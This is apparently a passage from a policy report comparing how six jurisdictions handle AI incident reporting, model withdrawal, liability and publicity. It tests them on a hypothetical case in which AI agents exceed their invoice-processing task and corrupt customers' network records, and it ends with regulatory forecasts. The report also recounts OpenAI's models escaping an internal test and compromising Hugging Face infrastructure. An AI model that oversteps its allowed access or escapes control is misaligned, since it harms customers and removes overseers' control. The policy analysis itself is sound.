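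Officials who see a danger can override the usual style only if they have a law they can use at once and a company they can reach. Lutnick had a broad export statute, and Fable ran on Anthropic's servers. He could not have recalled the model if Anthropic had published the weights. The British government lacks a comparable power over models built abroad, so it might respond to the same danger with a request. Mistrust of the company also seems to make a harsher response more likely, since Anthropic faced a licence requirement and OpenAI received a request.

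Restrictions tend to end when they do too much harm to the country's own people and companies, or when foreigners can get something equivalent elsewhere. Both happened with the encryption controls, though it took years. The Fable ban did harm at once because it also cut off American users, including people who defend computer networks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift it within two days. Anthropic's promises then gave him a way to do so without admitting a mistake.

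Courts matter more when a restriction lasts and someone who doesn't depend on the regulator's goodwill wants to fight it. Bernstein was an academic with pro bono lawyers and no products awaiting approval. If officials held back a developer's model for 30 days under the present framework, it would probably be released before a judge could rule. A longer ban, or a ban on publishing weights, would give a court time to rule.

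Even a successful challenge may leave part of the system in place. More than 25 years after the United States relaxed its controls on encryption exports, some of these exports still require a notice to the government or a technical review.

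## One AI incident under six systems

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 an American AI developer learns that AI agents built on its newest model have harmed forty customers in several countries. The customers were using the agents to process invoices. Without instruction, the agents got into other parts of the customers' networks and corrupted records there. Repairs and lost business cost an average of $1 million per customer, or $40 million in total. No one was injured, and the model is still on sale.

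The developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, used more than 10^26 operations to train the model and signed the EU's Code of Practice. Leading American developers don't offer their models in mainland China, so the example for China uses a Chinese developer with a public service that the internet regulator has cleared.

A similar incident has already happened. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models escaped from an internal security test in July and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and the EU's AI Office.

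### Whom the developer must tell

The EU has the clearest deadlines. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to property, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. The developer therefore has until Saturday 12 December to report to the AI Office, or until Wednesday if one of the customers is, say, a power company that can't restore its controls.

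The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. An analysis of the cause can follow in the updates, due at least every four weeks, or in a final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

A developer that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, has no fixed deadline for reporting an incident. The Act, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires it to report "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, but doesn't mention cyberattacks. Corrupted business records may count as harm to property, but a break-in that damaged nothing might not qualify. Herbosch argues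 that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

California has the only state frontier law already in force. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", in this case until 22 December, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines such incidents narrowly. Without a death or injury, the incident must involve either harm from an actual catastrophe or a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. Damaged records count as property under the law, but $40 million is far below the $1 billion threshold. The developer probably doesn't have to report the incident to California unless the agents also deceived it. A customer could still report it, because the state must accept reports from the public.

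The New York and Illinois laws take effect 25 days after the Monday in the example. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) shorten the deadline to 72 hours but keep California's narrow definition, so they probably wouldn't cover this incident either. There is no federal duty to report it as an AI incident. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the House draft would create one and send reports to the head of the federal testing centre.

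China has the shortest deadlines, but they apply mainly to the victims. Its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report and most other companies four. Companies must report a direct loss of 5 million yuan or more, about $700,000, so the average customer in the example would have to report. The Cybersecurity Law separately requires the developer to fix a security defect in its product and to inform users and the authorities. A 2021 rule allows two days to report a software vulnerability to the industry ministry, but it is unclear whether an agent's unprompted behaviour counts as one.

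Britain, Japan and South Korea set no deadline for the developer to report this as an AI incident. The Korean AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to report to the science ministry, but not within a fixed time after an incident. Older laws do set some deadlines. A Korean online service that suffers an intrusion has 24 hours to report it. If the corrupted records include personal data, British customers generally have 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator, and Japanese customers have three to five days to file a preliminary report.

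The EU Code and the Californian law require developers to report to officials, but not to warn other customers. A customer who hasn't yet noticed the damage may have to rely on its contract, data protection law or the developer's goodwill. China's duty to tell users about security defects is more direct, if it applies.

The answers would change if the agents had escaped from a test before release, as OpenAI's did. California's law covers models that a developer uses internally, while China's filing rules would not apply. The EU Code covers incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, but Euronews reported doubts about whether the AI Act itself covers a model that escapes from testing.

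### Who can inspect the model or stop its sale

None of the six governments automatically suspends sales after an incident like this. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that existing policies often don't specify who may intervene when an AI agent changes somebody else's system. On Monday, only the developer is certain to be able to switch the agents off.

The AI Office would first hold technical discussions with the developer, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If documents don't settle the matter, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* of the AI Act lets it ask for access to the model, including its source code, after consulting a board of member states.

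The Commission can then request the model's withdrawal under the European Commission's *Article 93*, and can fine a developer that ignores the request. A recital in the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives developers the procedural rights in an older EU product law. Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before officials act, though officials can shorten this in an emergency. An ordinary withdrawal would therefore be very unlikely before 21 December. The developer would then have about two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but would have to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspended the decision.

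The Commission's recent record suggests a much slower pace. A spokesman said in September that the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", Cornelißen reports. Yet in late November, four months after the Hugging Face incident, it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk.

In the United States, no official can order the model off sale under the state frontier laws, but a judge might do so under older consumer protection or injury law. The FTC, a state attorney general or a customer could ask for an injunction. They would have to convince the judge that the developer had probably broken the law and that waiting would cause further harm. The developer could oppose the request and appeal. Courts can act quickly, as when a judge halted the Oakland dumping within days of the first load. A federal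 export restriction could be even faster, but it depends on a security rationale. The government's own testers can inspect the model only if the developer agrees, but the FTC can subpoena documents, and customers who sue can demand them.

No AI law gives British officials this power. The AI Security Institute can examine the model by invitation. The data protection regulator could order the developer to stop handling personal data in a particular way, and the developer would have 28 days to appeal to a tribunal. The order would help only if the agents had misused personal data. In Japan, officials could investigate and ask the developer to suspend sales, but the developer would not have to comply and would have no order to appeal.

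South Korea's science ministry could inspect the developer and order it to end any violation of the AI Basic Act. The developer could contest the order in court within 90 days. But damage caused by an agent isn't necessarily a violation. If the developer had carried out all the required risk management and its agents caused damage anyway, the ministry's power to stop sales would be doubtful.

China's internet regulator can require the developer to explain its training data and algorithms, test the service and suspend it. It can also get the same result with a phone call, because the developer will need its approval for the next model. On paper, the developer has 60 days to seek an official review and six months to sue.

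### Who pays

None of the AI laws compensates the forty customers, and any fines would go to the state, so what the customers recover depends mostly on their contracts with the developer. Suppose each customer paid the developer $200,000 last year and its contract limits compensation to one year's fees. Together they could then recover at most $8 million of their $40 million loss, even if the developer admitted fault. Criminal hacking laws would be little help, since the main American and British offences require a person who meant to gain access.

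American federal courts often presume that forty claimants are enough for a class action. But many business contracts require private arbitration of disputes, which could prevent a class action. Customers who get to court may also have trouble suing for negligence, because American courts usually refuse damages for purely financial losses and disagree about whether lost data counts as property damage.

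The EU's new product liability rules don't help these customers either. They compensate only individuals and don't cover data used for work. They also apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and this model was released two days too early. European customers would have to sue under national contract or injury law.

An English court can reject an unreasonable limit on liability in a company's standard terms, though a contract governed by California law may avoid that test. Japan and South Korea limit strict product liability to physical goods, so customers there would probably have to prove breach of contract or negligence. Chinese customers could also sue the developer.

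Customers would find it harder to prove their case outside the United States. Only the developer has full records of how it trained and tested the model, and German and Japanese courts give claimants much less power than American courts do to demand the other side's documents. An American customer's lawyers could read those records, though the customer might not win more money.

### What the public learns

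None of the six countries' AI laws requires the developer to publish an account of this incident. The EU's AI Office keeps incident reports largely confidential. California's first anonymised summary is due in January 2027, but would include this incident only if it qualified as critical. Japanese, British and Korean officials can publish what they find, but don't have to. In China the authorities decide what to release.

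A victim could instead be the first to make the incident public. A company listed on an American stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A loss of $1 million would be material to a small company but not to a large bank. Lawsuits could reveal much more, unless the developer settles early. A developer may also publish the facts itself, as OpenAI did.

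| | Developer's deadline for this incident | Who may inspect the model | Who may order it off sale | How the developer can challenge the order | How victims get paid | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably none; California's 15 days apply only to critical incidents | Testers by invitation; FTC and litigants can demand records | A judge | Oppose it in court, then appeal | Lawsuit or arbitration | Court filings and stock market disclosures |
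| European Union | 5 days under the Code | AI Office and its experts | The Commission | General Court, within about two months | National contract or injury law | Little unless officials or the developer publish it |
| United Kingdom | None under an AI law | AI Security Institute, by invitation | Nobody under an AI law | No AI order to challenge | Contract or negligence claim | What officials or the developer choose to say |
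| Japan | None under the AI law | Officials, if the developer agrees | Nobody under the AI law | No AI order to challenge | Contract or negligence claim | What officials or the developer choose to say |
| South Korea | No fixed deadline | Science ministry | Science ministry, if there is a violation | Court, within 90 days | Contract or negligence claim | What officials or the developer choose to say |
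| China | 2 days if the fault is a vulnerability; victims have 1 to 4 hours | Internet regulator | Internet regulator | Official review or lawsuit, both rare | Civil lawsuit | What the authorities allow |

### From the first day to the second year

| Period | What the law requires | What depends on a decision |
|---|---|---|
| First day, 7 December | Chinese victims report within hours; Korean online services have until Tuesday | Whether the developer switches off the agents and warns other customers |
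| First month, to 6 January | Personal data reports in Europe and Britain within 72 hours; EU incident report by 12 December; California report by 22 December if the incident qualifies | Whether the AI Office asks for access, an American judge issues an injunction or China's regulator suspends the service |
| First two years, to December 2028 | EU updates every four weeks, then a final report; annual state summaries; Illinois audits from 2028 | Whether the Commission imposes a fine, American customers settle and the British Parliament passes a law |

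The early deadlines are slow compared with the agents, which would damage fifty more companies before the EU's five days ran out if they continued at ten a day. In the second year, the Illinois audit could be the first compulsory outside check of the developer's safety procedures in the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state's requirement to publish a safety framework also starts only in 2028. An auditor might therefore review the developer's new procedures but learn little about how it handled the 2026 incident.

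The EU's final report should be more useful, but its reliability depends on the developer. Uuk reports that civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, and to follow up its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market withdrawals.

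### If the developer refuses to stop

A developer that suspends the agents on Monday and answers questions would have a similar few weeks under all six systems. Officials would ask what had happened, and engineers would look for the cause. Having a statute matters most if the developer denies the problem and keeps selling.

The Commission could then move from discussions to imposing a fine or a withdrawal, and China's regulator could suspend the service. British and Japanese officials would have to rely on publicity, older laws or their relationship with the company. South Korea's ministry might issue an order, but the maximum fine would be only 0.05 per cent of the damage in this case.

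Small changes in the law would remove some of these differences. If the British Parliament adopted the EU's five-day rule, officials would get a report by Saturday and could still handle the case through negotiation. California could cover this incident by lowering its damage threshold and still leave enforcement to the attorney general and the courts. The reports are missing in both places more because of the wording of the law, or the lack of one, than because of regulatory style.

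New powers would have less effect on how officials and companies use them. The EU's AI Office prefers to begin with discussions, even though the Commission can have a model withdrawn. An American agency with the same power would probably face a lawsuit over its first withdrawal order, unless the developer needed the agency's goodwill for its next release. Large developers in China already have the right to sue the regulator but hardly ever use it.

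## What the account forecasts, and how it compares with rival explanations

The hypothetical incident mostly tested laws that already exist. Knowing a country's regulatory style should also help us forecast future laws and decisions. A forecast with a date can turn out to be wrong, so it tests the idea more severely than another explanation of past events would.

### From a style to a forecast

The best starting point for forecasting when the European Commission will first fine a developer under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models is its record under similar laws. The Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest online platforms, began to bind those companies in March 2024, and the Commission fined Apple and Meta 13 months later. The Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks, began to bind large platforms in August 2023, and the Commission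 fined X 27 months later. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August 2026, so the same intervals would put the first fine in September 2027 or November 2028.

We also need to know what produced the record to judge whether it is likely to repeat. The Commission usually talks to a company, demands documents, opens formal proceedings and considers the company's offers before it imposes a fine. These steps take at least a year, so formal proceedings should start well before any fine.

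Then we need an outcome that anyone can check by a fixed date, such as a fine on a model developer by 31 December 2028. For example, Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) asks whether a judge will block any part of California's SB 53 before that date. Small differences in wording can change the answer. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* asked about a binding federal AI law before 2026. The forecasters put the chance at 1 per cent, and no such law passed. But in 2025 Congress did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Under the question's terms this was a law about publication, so it didn't count, but it could have counted under looser wording.

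If a fine took as long as either past interval, it would come before the deadline, so the record alone suggests a probability well above a half. We then adjust for factors that the record doesn't include. Trump's threats over European fines and the AI Office's small enforcement team make an early fine less likely, while the AI agents that escaped from their developers' tests make one more likely. These adjustments might bring the probability down to 50 per cent, though someone else could reasonably say 35 or 65.

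In *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe a workshop on whether the American government will lead a project to build advanced AI. They gave six professional forecasters and five policy experts data on who had led past innovations. The participants investigated the question, discussed it and made estimates. The researchers then combined these estimates, which makes the result depend less on one person's judgment.

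### Testing the method on 2022

We can also ask what someone who knew only the six governments' habits would have forecast at the end of 2022. Anyone writing those forecasts in 2026 already knows what happened, so the test can't be entirely fair. We can partly correct for this by separating the forecasts that needed some insight from those that repeated existing plans. The Commission had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with national authorities as the main enforcers and technical standards to supply the details. In July 2022 the British government had proposed leaving AI to existing regulators. Japan's industry ministry had concluded in 2021 that general binding rules were unnecessary for the time being, and China was already regulating one kind of algorithm at a time.

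| System | Forecast from style alone | Already planned in 2022? | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress passes no frontier AI law, and states act first | No | Right |
| United States | State safety laws let private citizens sue over violations | No | Wrong: only attorneys general can sue for penalties |
| United States | Officials need a court or a public procedure to stop a model | No | Wrong: one letter took two models out of use |
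| European Union | A detailed statute covers AI in general | Yes | Right |
| European Union | National authorities enforce the rules on advanced AI | Yes | Wrong: the Commission enforces those for frontier models |
| European Union | Technical standards supply the details | Yes | Half right: a negotiated code does this for frontier models |
| United Kingdom | Existing regulators oversee AI without a new statute | Yes | Right |
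| United Kingdom | Developers give officials access without a law | No | Half right: access lapsed in September 2026 |
| Japan | Officials rely on guidance and don't fine developers | Yes | Right |
| South Korea | No clear forecast | – | Not scored |
| China | Regulators cover one use of AI at a time | Yes | Right |
| China | A public chatbot needs official clearance before launch | No | Right |

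The account scores 7 out of 11, with half a point for each half-right forecast. The six forecasts that repeated existing plans account for 4.5 points, and the other five for 2.5. Someone with no theory could have scored the same 4.5 by assuming that governments would do what they had announced. South Korea has no score because Kagan's argument allowed for either detailed rules or wide official discretion, so almost any result would have fit.

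The European miss followed from a technological surprise. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) recounts that legislators added the category of general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared, so the first draft had named no enforcer for it. The miss on the export letter occurred because national security gave American officials a faster route than the usual one.

Kagan's argument could perhaps explain the missing right to sue. Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governor's office in all three states with frontier laws, so legislators had less reason to fear that a hostile executive would not enforce their laws. But such explanations are easy to find afterwards, so the forecast should still count as wrong.

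The forecasts also do not cover timing. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A forecaster who relied on American regulatory style would probably not have predicted either decision.

### Rival explanations

A rival account is useful if it explains some of those failed forecasts. Harcourt and colleagues considered pressure groups, attitudes to risk and the structure of federalism as possible reasons why American and European regulatory styles differ. These factors might also shape AI rules directly, whatever a country's style.

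The simplest rival explanation is where the leading developers are based. It explains better than regulatory style why Anthropic and OpenAI withheld new models from British testers in September 2026, since both companies answer first to the US government. But if governments mainly protected local companies, California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, should have been among the last states to regulate frontier models. Instead, it passed the first such law.

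Economic interest can also shape regulation through lobbying and fear of falling behind, wherever a company is based. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* reports that the Commission retreated from parts of the AI Act in the same week that a draft of Trump's order against state AI laws leaked. Regulatory style doesn't explain why two such different systems moved to loosen their rules at the same time.

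Party control explains why Biden's order was short-lived, since the Constitution, the courts and the agencies were the same when Trump revoked it. It explains British policy poorly, because Labour promised binding rules before replacing the Conservatives in 2024, then kept their approach. American legislators also do not divide neatly by party. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that two Republicans proposed a federal law in July with independent audits and incident reporting, and that the Democrat Lori Trahan cosponsored it.

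Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, divides the digital world into three "empires": a market-driven American one, a state-driven Chinese one and a rights-driven European one. Her account explains the content of rules better than Kagan's does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine frameworks for frontier AI, found that all the current American state bills define catastrophe by deaths and financial damage. The European code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. But one would hardly expect a market-driven government to take a popular product away from its own citizens, as the United States did with Fable. It is also unclear what Bradford's three categories predict for Britain, Japan or South Korea.

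*How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) argues that economic interests and technical disagreements don't fully explain why AI policies diverge, and puts more weight on the stories a nation tells about itself and about the government's role in technology. This account helps explain why Trump called off the signing of a voluntary testing order in May 2026, reportedly because he worried about losing ground to China. A story about American leadership can make even a mild rule look like a surrender. The account is less useful for explaining why legislators in Sacramento and officials in Brussels, with quite different national stories, ended up requiring similar safety frameworks. The American story can also justify both releasing a model quickly and keeping it from foreigners.

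### Do the rules spread from Brussels?

The similarity between Sacramento and Brussels might instead come from copying. In 2012 Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set standards for the rest of the world. Other governments may copy an EU law, or companies may follow it everywhere because that is cheaper than making a separate product for Europe. The effect requires a large market, strict rules and officials able to enforce them. Companies must also be unable to escape the rules by moving elsewhere and find it hard to separate their European business from the rest.

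European privacy law met these conditions well. Crum notes that it inspired laws in California and Brazil, and that companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide. He doubts that the AI Act will have the same effect, partly because companies can easily sell different AI products in different countries. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld its new image-reading models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. The Act also leaves so much to later standards and codes that other governments have few fixed rules to copy. Crum expects regulators to watch one another's experiments and borrow what works, a process that political scientists call experimentalist governance.

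In July 2026 the GW Regulatory Studies Center argued that the three American state laws were moving the United States towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act. It pointed out that both the AI Act and the House draft based on the state laws follow the pattern of product-safety legislation. Each defines the product and the responsible company, requires a check against safety requirements, and makes companies report serious incidents.

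The resemblance is real, but part of the comparison is misleading. The center calls the American draft more demanding because it requires an independent assessment, while a European manufacturer can declare that its own product complies. But self-declaration belongs to the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. CSIS notes that, for the most powerful models, the European code does require outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

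Similarity between laws also doesn't show who copied whom. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* treats California's new transparency laws, including one that makes companion chatbots identify themselves, as a return of the Brussels effect. But California had already passed a law in 2018 requiring some bots to identify themselves, three years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

CSIS offers a more convincing explanation, that the American and European rules developed together. It calls Biden's order the first internationally influential document on frontier AI, and most of the state bills still use the order's computing threshold. The same few companies lobbied everywhere, and many of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed SB 1047, then chaired a group that helped draft the European code. Rishi Bommasani,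 a Stanford researcher, worked on both the code and the expert report that California commissioned after the veto.

The borrowing is easier to trace within the United States. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls New York's decision to rewrite its law to resemble California's an example of the "Sacramento Effect". Borrowing explains that decision better than regulatory style does, because New York's legislature had first passed a rather different bill. Borrowing explains Britain less well, since Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act even though few countries have closer ties to the EU market.

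The evidence so far suggests that different explanations account for different aspects of AI governance. Borrowing and shared experts explain much of what the rules contain, while party control and economic interest help explain when governments tighten or loosen them. Regulatory style is most useful for explaining who enforces the rules and how, although some of its predictions about enforcement were also wrong in the backward test.

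### Eight forecasts for 2027 to 2030

The following forecasts are this report's own inferences. They concern new events from January 2027 onwards, except the Japanese forecast, which concerns the law in force at its deadline. The last column gives evidence that would weaken the reasoning behind a forecast, even if the forecast came true.

| Forecast | Probability | Mechanism | What would count against it |
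|---|---|---|---|
| Congress enacts binding safety duties for frontier developers by 31 December 2028 | 35% | Divided power makes agreement difficult, especially on who enforces the duties | Democrats quickly accept a law that only the president's officials can enforce |
| An American jury finds an AI developer liable for a death or physical injury linked to a chatbot by 31 December 2028 | 55% | Victims can sue under older injury law without an official's permission | Appeals courts treat chatbot output as protected speech |
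| The Commission fines a general-purpose model developer under the AI Act by 31 December 2028 | 50% | Talks lead to formal proceedings, then to a fine | The Commission opens no formal proceedings by the end of 2027 |
| Britain gives officials a legal power to demand frontier models before release by 31 December 2029 | 30% | Ministers prefer voluntary access and fear losing foreign models | Ministers introduce a bill while voluntary access is working well |
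| Japan still has no fines for frontier developers under an AI law on 31 December 2029 | 85% | Officials rely on guidance and long relationships | Parliament adds fines without a major accident or scandal |
| South Korea fines a foreign model developer under its AI Basic Act by 31 December 2028 | 15% | The ministry that enforces the law also promotes the industry | The ministry opens several cases against foreign developers in 2027 |
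| China requires public chatbots to pass a test for catastrophic risks before launch by 31 December 2028 | 45% | The internet regulator can add a test to its existing filing system | A serious incident leads only to more voluntary guidance |
| An American, British or EU authority uses a binding order to stop or delay a model's first public release by 31 December 2030 | 60% | American officials can use export law without waiting for Congress | Developers keep agreeing to informal requests, so officials need no orders |

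The first forecast depends heavily on the November elections. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes the new majority's plans, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional oversight in the coming year. Passing a law is harder than holding hearings, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published the morning after the vote, reported that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Even then, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

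Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think a federal standard is possible but don't expect the election to end the patchwork of state laws. An estimate of 35 per cent for the chance of a federal standard may be too low, since both parties have already worked on detailed texts. The main reason for caution is that a deal has to settle both pre-emption and enforcement, and each side could prefer no law to losing on either.

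The British deadline falls after the next general election, which must take place by August 2029, so two governments will have a chance to act. Another loss of access to American models could also push ministers in either direction, since it would show both that a voluntary system is weak and that Britain depends on those models.

The probability for China is below one half because officials have so far addressed catastrophic risks only in guidance, and because a strict test could slow Chinese companies trying to catch up with American ones.

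### How these compare with published forecasts

The last forecast in the table has the closest published counterpart. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. The typical member of each group gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The typical expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028 and 75 per cent by 2034. These figures imply that, from 2028 onwards, the chance of a first restriction is roughly 16 to 18 per cent each year if none has happened yet.

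The survey closed on 10 June 2026, two days before the export letter. The institute decided that the letter didn't count because Fable and Mythos 5 were already out. Still, the letter showed that American officials had a power they could use and were willing to use it, which is the main reason for choosing 60 per cent here. The figure isn't higher because OpenAI limited its next model after only a request. Some of the surveyed forecasters had argued that voluntary restraint would replace government action in this way.

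Other published forecasts are harder to compare because they define a qualifying law differently. Manifold's small play-money market, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027*, has shown a 24 per cent chance of pre-emption. A law that only blocked state rules would count in that market but not towards the first forecast in the table, which requires duties on developers. LawAI thought the most likely result of an earlier attempt to negotiate pre-emption was that nothing would come of it.

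Manifold's market *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 26 per cent for a new safety requirement in 2026. The order that Trump signed in June was voluntary. Lutnick's letter was the strongest federal action of the year against an AI model, but it would probably not count because it was neither a statute nor an executive order.

State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation* revisits a prediction that Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. The order he signed relied on lawsuits instead. Someone considering regulatory style might have expected this, since American governments often use the courts to settle who has authority.

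### How much confidence the forecasts deserve

Even if the eight forecasts do well, they will prove little. A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score,

Score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If the eight probabilities in the table are exactly right, their average score should be about 0.21. But luck would typically move that average up or down by about 0.055, even if the outcomes were independent. A sound method could therefore easily do worse than somebody who answered 50 per cent every time.

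Comparing more countries would help, but only a few host frontier developers or have specific rules for them. Most AI rules are less than four years old, and some governments have changed course in that time. Company safety frameworks became the basis of laws within about two years, and a new technical development could make them a poor guide just as quickly.

The outcomes aren't independent either, because governments copy one another and react to the same events. A serious AI accident in 2027 could make Congress, the Commission, the British Parliament and China's regulator all more likely to act. If several of those forecasts then came true, the accident might explain the result better than four different regulatory styles would.
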